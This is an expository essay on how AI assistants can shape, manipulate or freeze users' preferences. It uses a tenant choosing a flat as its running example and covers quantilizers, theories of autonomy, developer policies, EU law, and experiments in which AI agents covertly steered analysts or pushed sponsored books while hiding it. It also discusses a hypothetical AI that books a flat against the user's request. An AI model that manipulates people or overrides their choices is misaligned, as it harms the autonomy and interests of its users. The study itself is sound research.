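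4. It chooses the plan with the best result.

Talking her down and booking C now scores 0, while asking and booking A or B scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part, because its actions have no effect on that part in the model it optimizes.

In an example of the method, a robot earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective chooses as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it goes the long way round and gets 1 point. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

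This flexibility is useful if the tenant's standard changes because she has lost her job. It is less desirable if the AI has accidentally discouraged her. The next calculation then starts from 65, and the AI can book flat C even though it did not aim to lower her standard.

The estimate in the second step is also difficult to make, because nobody can observe the same tenant both with and without the AI's remarks. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally identify these effects once they extend beyond a single step. Designers have to use a simulation, make assumptions about how preferences normally develop, or treat the tenant's current preferences as fixed.

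The method also removes an incentive to offer some helpful prompts. The AI still gains from asking the tenant what she wants, because her answer improves its knowledge. But if it asks her to imagine a Tuesday night above the bar and she forms a preference for quiet as a result, it gains nothing from that new preference. It would need another reason to offer such prompts, such as an instruction from its designers.

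### Change without any incentive

An AI can alter preferences without gaining from it. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part *stable* if such side effects are unlikely to be harmful, and their method, path-specific objectives, is safe only when it is stable. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

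Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem in a model of personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running estimate M of its user's values V and updates it as the user changes. The assistant also pulls the user towards this estimate by an amount

α · (M − V)

where α measures how strongly it influences them. Suppose the importance that a tenant gives to quiet has risen to 10, but the assistant's estimate is still 6. If α is 0.25, the assistant pulls her back to 9. It isn't trying to change her, but it serves the person she used to be, and this makes it harder for her to become someone else.

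In the same model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close. User and assistant can therefore agree while neither keeps up with a change in circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues find that assistants with a fixed strength of influence can keep people holding outdated values, and suggest that more adaptive ones would reduce the risk. The model assumes that assistants influence people this way, so it can't show how strong the effect is in real life.

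In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that systems built to satisfy human intentions will tend towards reshaping them. In their simulations, even an influence on values that was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences could change a person's goals drastically. This claim about AI systems' tendency seems too strong for an AI that can already meet a fixed standard honestly, since it has nothing to gain from changing a person's intentions. But the hard limits they propose on how far an AI can affect values would also restrain accidental influence, which a better objective might not.

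### Staying close to ordinary advisers

Another approach is to keep the AI from doing anything that ordinary advisers rarely do. A *quantilizer*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, starts from a base distribution, such as the acts of human advisers weighted by how often they choose them. It ranks the acts by expected result and picks at random from the top part. If q is the size of that part and D(a) is how often ordinary advisers choose act a, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is at most

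D(a) / q

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of advisers' acts makes each act in that tenth ten times as likely as it is among advisers. If one in a thousand of the advisers' acts is manipulative, at most one in a hundred of the quantilizer's will be. An AI that always chose the best-scoring act might choose manipulation every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, which is safer than searching the heap by a rule that might lead straight to the rotten one.

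*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, presents quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. It also replies to Armstrong's objection that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. Ordinary advisers almost never build a maximizer, so a quantilizer will rarely build one, even if doing so has the best expected result.

The bound is much weaker over a long conversation. If a manipulation takes three acts and the AI quantilizes each separately, the manipulation can be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as among ordinary advisers. Treating the whole conversation as one act brings the factor back to ten, but the AI needs to know how often advisers have each kind of conversation.

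Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simple games with imperfect measures of success. In one, the measure rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than maximizers did in all three games, but they did clearly better than imitation of the human players only in the hopping game and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also shows that the guarantee on performance fails if an act can have unlimited benefits that the measure leaves out, although the limit on how often the AI chooses each act still holds.

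How safe the quantilizer is depends on which advisers supply its base distribution. If one in ten of their acts is manipulative, and the AI ranks acts by whether the tenant ends up satisfied, those acts could fill the top tenth. The quantilizer would then manipulate her every time without exceeding its bound. Rental agents who earn commission on each signed lease would be a poor source for the base distribution. Advisers at a tenants' charity would be better, if there were enough records of what they say to people who want a quiet flat and a short commute.

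## When is it legitimate to shape how someone deliberates?

Advisers at a tenants' charity influence their clients by asking questions, pointing out drawbacks and deciding which flat to mention first. Hardly anyone objects, even when a client leaves wanting something different. A change in what someone wants is legitimate if it came about by an acceptable process, whatever the person now prefers, but it is difficult to say which processes are acceptable.

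Here are four things an AI might do for the tenant who is choosing between quiet and a short commute:

- It asks whether she cares more about quiet or the commute.
- She says she wants quiet and asks for the best case against it, and the AI gives her one.
- It shuffles the listings without telling her, to see which flat she stops at.
- She asks for a quiet room for the month before her lease starts. The AI books one above a bar, five minutes from work, to find out whether she would come to prefer it.

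The table shows how each case does on five possible tests.

| Test | Clarifying question | Requested counter-argument | Hidden reordering | Unrequested trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she agree beforehand? | In effect, by asking for help | Yes | No | No |
| Would she approve afterwards? | Almost certainly | Probably | Only the flat, unless someone tells her about the method | Perhaps, because the trial changed her |
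| Could she steer or stop it? | Yes | Yes | No | Only if she can move out |
| Would she want it if fully informed? | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Hard to know without the trial |
| Does the AI need it if it already knows of a good enough flat? | No | Her request is reason enough | No | No |

### Agreeing beforehand

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework that lists reasons why influence may be wrong, suggests that consent separates strenuous exercise from forced labour. The counter-argument easily passes this test because the tenant asked for it, knowing it might talk her out of wanting quiet.

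Nobody agrees to every question in advance, but someone who asks for help finding a flat can expect a few questions about flats.

The tenant could consent to hidden reordering without spoiling the experiment by agreeing at the start that the AI will sometimes vary the order, just as patients join a drug trial without knowing which pill they will get. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish hiding the intention to influence someone from hiding the means. For example, someone may know that a social media feed is designed to keep them watching, but not that it does so by recommending content increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. Under a general agreement, the tenant would know what the AI intends, but not when it is changing the order.

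An agreement can also be too general to count as meaningful consent. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users and shifted the emotions they expressed. Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent, and the journal that published the study later expressed concern that participants had no chance to opt out. An AI company could put a similar clause in its terms of service, and few users would read it.

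Requiring consent for everything would be too strict. If an AI learns that a flat's boiler has failed a safety inspection, it should tell the tenant without waiting for permission. The unrequested trial is worse than merely acting without her consent, because she asked for a quiet room and the AI overruled her.

### Approving afterwards

An AI could act first and later ask the tenant whether she is glad it did. Suppose she gets used to the noise above the bar, enjoys walking to work and says the AI was right. Her approval seems to justify the trial, but the trial also produced that approval.

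In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why such approval proves little. Someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person remember the brainwashing as "seeing the light". Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may know that they would be glad to have read it and still have good reason not to read it.

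Approval afterwards is some evidence that a trial suited the person, but regret is usually stronger evidence that it didn't. Suppose half of all such trials suit the tenants by the standards they held beforehand. 90% of tenants approve when the trial suited them and, because people adapt, 80% approve when it didn't. A tenant's approval then raises the probability that the trial suited her from 50% to only 53%, while her regret lowers it to 33%.

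Her answer also depends on what the AI asks her to approve. After a hidden reordering, she may be happy with flat C without knowing that she took it because it came first. The AI has to tell her about the method to find out whether she approves of it, as psychologists do when they explain a deception at the end of an experiment. Asking people the method hasn't yet affected, such as tenants about to start looking, would be better still.

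### Steering the change oneself

In *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it happened. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. Most people would object only to how Elsa's taste changed.

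Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel chose to begin, and could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meeting, but the cult's methods then took away her ability to turn back.

In Ammann's third example, a recommendation system shows Finley video after video about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the platform had a commercial interest in making the videos hard to stop watching.

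Daniel couldn't yet appreciate what he was looking for. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his *proleptic*, meaning they rest on a value the person only partly grasps. A tenant who suspects she would enjoy living in the middle of town has such a reason to try a month above the bar. If the AI offers her the month and she accepts, she is much like Daniel. If the AI books it without asking, she is more like Finley, and worse off than Finley if she can't cancel.

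Ammann's account fits hidden reordering less well, because the order of a list can change which flat the tenant takes without changing what she values. But she can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about, and that seems reason enough to object.

The ability to stop isn't always desirable. Someone giving up smoking may want a friend to hide the cigarettes and ignore later pleas for them. Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some changes people would have welcomed. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless each person could back out. She thinks giving up the test would risk much worse outcomes. She also calls the account provisional and wants to try it on parenting and education, where adults shape the values of children who can't yet direct the process themselves.

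### What a fully informed person would want

Perhaps the AI should do whatever the tenant would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Philosophers developed the idea of informed preferences as an account of what is good for a person, and they disagree about how to define the informed person.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that Richard Brandt defined something as good if a person would still desire it after a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect their desires. The facts come from the science of their day, publicly available evidence and logic.

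Peter Railton instead asked what a person would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and reasoned without error. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts, and that only Railton's version concerns what someone would want themselves to want.

A fully informed tenant already knows whether she prefers quiet, so she doesn't need the clarifying question herself. But she would want the AI to ask the actual tenant, who doesn't know yet. Railton's version therefore explains why the question is helpful, while Brandt's, taken literally, doesn't.

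Velleman objected that the same fact can affect someone's desires differently depending on how they represent it. A tenant can learn how loud the bar is from a figure in decibels or from a recording made at midnight. Both are accurate, but the recording may put her off the flat when the figure doesn't. Brandt's definition doesn't settle which she should use, so an AI that chooses for her may influence what she wants. Loeb (1995) adds that if only the science of the day counts, what is good for a person depends implausibly on when they live.

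Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed self has to know what each is like, which may require living both. As the writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, if the informed self lives them one after another, the earlier life affects how it experiences the later one. Someone who remembers years of silence won't hear the noise from a bar the way someone who has always lived above one does. If the informed self forgets each life before starting the next, it may reach conflicting verdicts, with no obvious way to choose between them.

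Gwern replies that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. Satisficing also makes the problem easier, because the AI only needs to know whether an informed tenant would find a particular flat acceptable, not how she would rank every possible life. She might be content with either A or C even if she can't rank them.

Connie Rosati, whose paper calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, made two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review:

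- The adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. To understand how blunt criticism hurts someone's friends, the adviser has to feel for those friends. A person without that sympathy may see no reason to care what a sympathetic adviser wants.
- Someone choosing between an attentive life and an obtuse one is choosing what kind of person to be. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled personality left from which to prefer one.

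Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections may not apply to a more modest theory, based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025) also argues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics claim. The more modest theory is enough for many decisions about flats. An AI can work out that the tenant wouldn't want flat B if she knew about the live music on Fridays, without imagining a version of her who has lived every possible life.

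Carlsmith raises a more fundamental objection about who decides what counts as an ideal version of someone. People's minds don't contain a distinct goal that a designer could keep fixed while adding information. What they would want after reflection may depend on which books they read first or whom they met, so someone has to choose the procedure for reflection. The person's present attitudes could settle the choice, but those attitudes may conflict, and they could then never turn out to be mistaken. If the person's idealized attitudes settle it, the argument is circular.

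Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, that wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, for reasons he can't understand. He can't tell whether this being has discovered something wonderful or gone badly wrong. He concludes that our hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them. He still expects most of them to agree on some things, such as not wanting to spend their lives eating bricks.

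The AI can't determine whether a fully informed tenant would want the trial above the bar without first learning how the month would go, which is what the trial is for. It can be more confident about the hidden reordering, because an informed tenant would probably want the AI to tell her about it, whichever flat suits her best.

### Whether the AI needs to know

An AI that passes all these tests may still not need to intervene. When a government restricts a right, courts often ask whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. A similar test could allow an AI to intervene to learn someone's preferences only if the information could change what the AI does and there is no gentler way to get it.

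This condition is stricter for a satisficer than for a maximizer. A maximizer can nearly always argue that it might find a better result if it knew more. If the tenant's standard is 65 and flat C is available, a satisficing AI already has an adequate option, so it can't justify putting her above a bar for a month to learn more.

If her standard is 80, the AI does need to know more, but the clarifying question is enough if she knows what she wants. If she has never lived anywhere noisy, a trial might reveal more than a question, but she could learn just as much from a trial the AI offered her. The AI could also tell her that it has put the flats in random order and still see where she stops.

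More intrusive acts need a stronger justification. A ten-second question needs very little, and may be worth asking to catch something the AI hasn't thought of. The counter-argument the tenant requested doesn't need to teach the AI anything, because the tenant may just want to think the matter through.

The weak point is that the AI has to know what the tenant would consider good enough. A developer who wanted more data could always say that the tenant's standard was uncertain, and often it would be. One safeguard would be to make the AI state, before it intervenes, which flat it would choose for each possible answer. If it would choose flat C whatever the answer, it has no reason to intervene.

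### The case for stepping in

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin *Nudge* (2008) with a school cafeteria. Children take more of whatever food is easiest to see and reach. The person who arranges the food has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein think it may as well be the fruit. They defend such nudges if people can easily ignore them, if the nudges make people better off by their own judgement, and if their designers would be willing to defend them in public.

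Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. This is true, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. An AI listing flats for a tenant has to put one first, but it doesn't have to pick the order that most influences her choice. It could sort them by rent, tell her so, and let her change the order.

Nudges can also help people avoid mistakes without overruling them. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension and could leave at any time. In the first trial, 78% of those offered the plan joined it, and the average saving rate of those who joined rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. Some of them might have saved more anyway, since they had chosen to join, but the plan still changed their behaviour a great deal.

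An AI can also wrong someone by keeping their values from changing. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people who express a value as a number pay more attention to what the number measures and less to everything else. For example, a student who watches their grade average may neglect their curiosity. If an AI screens job applications by an employer's existing criteria, the employer may never meet the unusual candidate who would have changed their mind about what to look for.

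The same thing could happen to the tenant. If the AI scores flats only for quiet and commuting, it may never show her the one with the enormous window, and she won't discover how much she cares about light. An AI that never went beyond her stated preferences would make it harder for her to develop new ones, even though it would seem respectful. This is a good reason for the AI to add an unfamiliar flat to her list, but not to book it for her.

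### The case for leaving people to it

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the idea that planners can correct people's mistakes and uncover the preferences underneath. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a man called Joe who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. They ask what Joe would take if he had unlimited attention, memory, self-control and reasoning ability, but the story gives no basis for an answer. Finding cake more tempting because it is at the front isn't an error of reasoning, so better reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove the effect.

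In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should value opportunity instead, because people have reason to want the chance to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent and they can't justify them. In the flats example, the AI would make as many flats as possible easy for the tenant to find and take. It wouldn't have to decide whether the tenant who picks C on Monday and A on Tuesday has made a mistake.

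Sugden's view is a useful check on an AI that is too sure it knows what someone really wants. It is less helpful for a satisficer who stops at the first acceptable flat. She has the opportunity to take A whether it comes first or fortieth, but whether she takes it still depends on the order. Someone facing 10,000 listings also needs to narrow them down, and may want an AI's help.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worries less about AI helping people reflect than about who decides that it should. He thinks people should choose when and how AI helps them work out what they value, rather than having to accept whatever system is available because their competitors are using it. He would like AI systems to protect people from competition and keep their options open, so that they have time to decide.

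This fits the requested counter-argument well and rules out the trial, but it doesn't guarantee that people will deliberate well. Christiano has guessed that failures of deliberation could lose about a fifth of the future's potential value. His main worry is that people will lock in a bad view before they can reconsider it, so he leans towards restricting some binding commitments that AI might help them make. Even someone who wants people to direct their own reflection may therefore see a reason to limit what they can commit to.

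### Limits on how much an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran propose treating influence as something to control, much as an engineer keeps a machine within safe limits. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, but may use only those policies (rules for choosing its actions) that satisfy certain constraints. They suggest five:

1. *Inner coherence*. The AI shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. An AI that pushed someone to earn more for their family, until they never saw their family, would do badly here.
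2. *Reflective endorsement*. Looking back at the end, the person shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. *Bounded influence*. The AI shouldn't move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
4. *Epistemic integrity*. The AI shouldn't, on average, make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*. The less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

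Reflective endorsement is circular in the same way, because Kanwal and Tran measure it by the preferences the person holds at the end. Bounded influence helps, since an AI that can influence the tenant only slightly can't do much to create the tenant's approval.

The formula for bounded influence compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, the influence at that time is

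Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ under π] and E[θₜ under π₀]

The AI must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period within a budget B, and keep each Δ(t) below a maximum δ.

Suppose the AI checks once a month how much the tenant values quiet on a scale from 0 to 10, and its budget B is 6. A good question leads her to value quiet one point more than she otherwise would have, and the change lasts. The formula counts that point again every month, so the AI exceeds its budget in the seventh month, although it asked only one question. Over a long enough period, any lasting change would use up any budget, however welcome the change.

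The formula also misses some large changes because it compares averages. A month above the bar might be equally likely to raise the tenant's concern for quiet by three points or lower it by three. The average stays the same, so the trial uses none of the budget, even though it is certain to change her. Averaging the sizes of the possible changes, regardless of direction, would catch this. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control how fast preferences change, but it limits the size of the gap at each moment, so it allows a sudden change just below δ.

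Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch, and these faults look fixable. It is harder to decide what B, δ and the other limits should be, and what baseline the AI's influence should be measured against. They leave these questions open and don't say who should answer them. The baseline might be no intervention, but for an educational system they suggest a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention can protect harmful patterns such as addiction.

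The tenant could set the limits herself, which would respect her right to decide how much an AI may change her. But most people wouldn't know what a budget of six points means, and the AI could influence her choice of limits. Developers understand the system better but may profit from influencing her. A regulator could set a minimum level of protection for everyone, though not a limit that suits each person. It seems most sensible for a regulator to set the outer limits and let the tenant make them stricter.

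Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues look to journalism, advertising and research on human subjects for ways to govern influential algorithms. The rules for human-subjects research fit the hidden reordering best, because it is an experiment on a person. A university psychologist who wanted to run it would normally need approval from a committee with no stake in the result.

### What developers and the EU allow

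OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, forbids a model in its 2025 versions from steering users to pursue an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also encourages models to ask clarifying questions when a wrong guess would be worse than the inconvenience of answering.

These rules clearly allow the clarifying question and the requested counter-argument. Secretly reordering the flats to learn what the tenant likes is a less clear case, because the AI is arguably pursuing her aims rather than its own. The rule against an agenda therefore fits a model that promotes a political opinion better than one that experiments on someone for her own good.

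Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the tests above. It allows a model to change people's minds through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The hidden reordering would probably fail, for much the same reason it fails Thaler and Sunstein's requirement of a public defence. The unrequested trial conflicts with the constitution's instruction to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

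Both documents are company policies that can be revised, and a model doesn't always behave as its developer intends. Neither sets a measurable limit on how far a model may shift someone's preferences over months of use.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is law, and has applied since February 2025, but it prohibits much less. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following are true:

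- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

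Article 5 applies even if a company didn't intend the distortion, but it requires significant harm, which excludes most of what an AI might do to learn someone's preferences. If a hidden reordering leads the tenant to take flat C instead of A, she is worse off but still has a flat she considers good enough. The month above the bar isn't subliminal, because she will notice the bar on the first night. She might have a claim against the booking company for ignoring her request, but probably not under Article 5.

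## What does such shaping do to people's autonomy?

A tenant with no claim under Article 5 may still suspect that the AI decided what she wants, even if she likes her flat and nobody lied to her. Her worry is about autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their life by their own values and judgements.

Suppose she began her search torn between quiet and a short commute. Without her knowledge, her assistant tossed a coin to choose between them. It landed on quiet, and from then on the assistant made the best honest case for quiet whenever the subject arose. She now firmly wants quiet, has taken flat A and is happy there. Her preference is much clearer than it was, but she would be just as firm about wanting a short commute if the coin had landed the other way.

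### Four accounts of autonomy

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict hates the craving that drives him, while another is content to have it. Only the first has a will he doesn't want. Frankfurt offered this as a theory of free will, and others have applied it to autonomy. By this standard the tenant has lost no autonomy, because she wants quiet and is content to want it. Frankfurt also thought it didn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire.

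Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, thought it did matter. He added that a person's reflection must be free of influences, such as hypnosis or manipulation, that undermine their ability to think critically. Honest arguments usually exercise that ability. It is harder to say whether months of honest arguments for one side of a question would undermine it.

John Christman looks at how the desire developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether the person would have resisted the process if they had been paying attention to it. In later work, he asks whether they would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history. The tenant can't answer that until someone tells her about the coin. She might not mind, because the arguments for quiet were good. But if she feels that the wish for quiet was never really hers, Christman would say she has lost some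 autonomy, even if she still likes the flat.

Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), start from the fact that people become and stay autonomous among other people. Defenders of these accounts disagree about what autonomy requires. Andrea Westlund thinks autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments when someone challenges them. The tenant would meet this condition if she could explain to a sceptical friend why she gave up a ten-minute commute, but not if she had to go back to the assistant for the reasons. Marina Oshana thinks that someone under another's control isn't autonomous, however content they are. On Oshana's view, the developer's power over the assistant matters, because the developer could change what the assistant favours overnight and the tenant could do nothing about it.

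Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), sets three conditions for autonomy: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can choose little more than when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island who must spend every moment escaping a wild animal. Both make choices, but neither has an adequate range of options. An adequate range doesn't have to be the largest possible, so an assistant that cut 10,000 listings to six very different flats wouldn't necessarily make the tenant less autonomous.

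The accounts lead to different conclusions when an AI is good at clarifying what people want. Unlike the coin-tossing assistant, another assistant might ask neutral questions, correctly find that the tenant wants quiet, and then show her only quiet places. Frankfurt's account gives no grounds for objecting to either assistant. Christman's test could count against the coin-tossing assistant, but the tenant has little reason to disown a preference that neutral questions brought out. Raz could object to showing her only quiet places because this narrows her options, but he could object to the coin-tossing assistant only if making a one-sided case counts as manipulation.

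The tenant's better complaint about the coin is that someone designed the process and hid it from her, so she couldn't ask for the other side of the argument. Chance alone can't be the problem, because people get many of their tastes by accident, from the street they grew up on or the friend who called first. The tenant also had no settled preference for the assistant to displace.

### A coin toss among experts

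In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin put 50 professional analysts in nearly the same position as the tenant. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study data on a farm advisory programme, then recommended extending or ending it. During the analysis they made four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin toss, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

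The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. The agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, about 72% of these choices would have been different had the coin landed the other way.

Some analysts had already taken a side before they heard the agent's view. When the agent then argued for the other option, they switched in 60% of cases, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. (These are shares of the choices, not of the analysts.)

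Another toss decided which final recommendation the agent would favour, and this had a smaller effect. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't. Herdağdelen and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the cause of this difference. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four choices of method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent probably influenced the conclusion mainly through the calculations behind it. An assistant could similarly influence how the tenant scored flats, then leave her free to pick any of them.

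More than half the analysts thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agent influenced those who saw the recommendation as more their own about as much as those who gave the agent the main credit. People's sense that a judgement is their own therefore seems to be poor evidence of where it came from.

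TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. That is correct but incomplete. The analysts had real reasons for what they did, and many could probably have defended them to a colleague, as Westlund requires. But the other side had equally respectable reasons, and a coin flip determined which side's reasons they heard in full.

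The experiment probably overstates what happens in normal work. Obozrevatel reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings so they could measure the effect. The options were also nearly evenly matched, which is when a push should matter most. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent was also useful. Three of the 50 people who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it, although those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average.

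The agent's task was to persuade the analysts, not to learn their preferences. But an AI that learned from their choices would have recorded the results of the coin tosses as the analysts' own preferences. If many people used the same model, its leanings would come back to the developer as apparently independent evidence of what people want.

### Whether people notice

An older example of influence that people don't notice comes from an experiment described in The Transmitter. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices, which influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

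Experience may still help in other cases. In an exploratory comparison from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI investment advice, the 152 less experienced participants moved further towards the AI's view than the 88 more experienced ones and felt more influenced. Among the 50 analysts, neither experience nor trust in AI made a reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). However, a moderate difference could go undetected in a group that small.

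*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured awareness directly. The Princeton University researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading language models. They marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and, in three of the five groups, instructed the AI to persuade people to choose those books.

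| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. When the AI tried to persuade people and there were no labels, only 22.3% of them noticed any bias.

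Listing books first made little difference, so the effect came mostly from the AI's wording. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI had added warnings to the other books or described them flatly. All the options remained available, but the AI had made most of them look dull. We would miss this if we used a version of Raz's account based only on the number of options.

Labels may work better than the table suggests. The 5.7-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but given the uncertainty, the true reduction could be about 12 points. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups came from different rounds of the experiment.

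After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Those the AI had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI had produced genuine conviction, but that seems too strong, because most people in every group preferred the dollar.

The researchers then came close to applying Christman's test by revealing which books were sponsored and letting everyone decide again. In the groups the AI had tried to persuade, roughly a third had kept their book, and that share fell by about 5 percentage points, so about one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up. The rest stood by their choice even after learning how it came about. But so little was at stake that they may not have cared.

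*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tested more serious choices. In this trial, 233 participants made decisions about money and about emotional matters such as conflicts. Some of the AI advisers were covertly manipulative, and these significantly shifted people's choices and ratings. An adviser with only a hidden aim could be as effective as one that also used established psychological tactics. A developer therefore can't make an AI safe just by leaving out the tactics if the AI still has an incentive to steer people.

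### Ordinary use and dependence

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied an AI that was just answering its users, with no hidden aim. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

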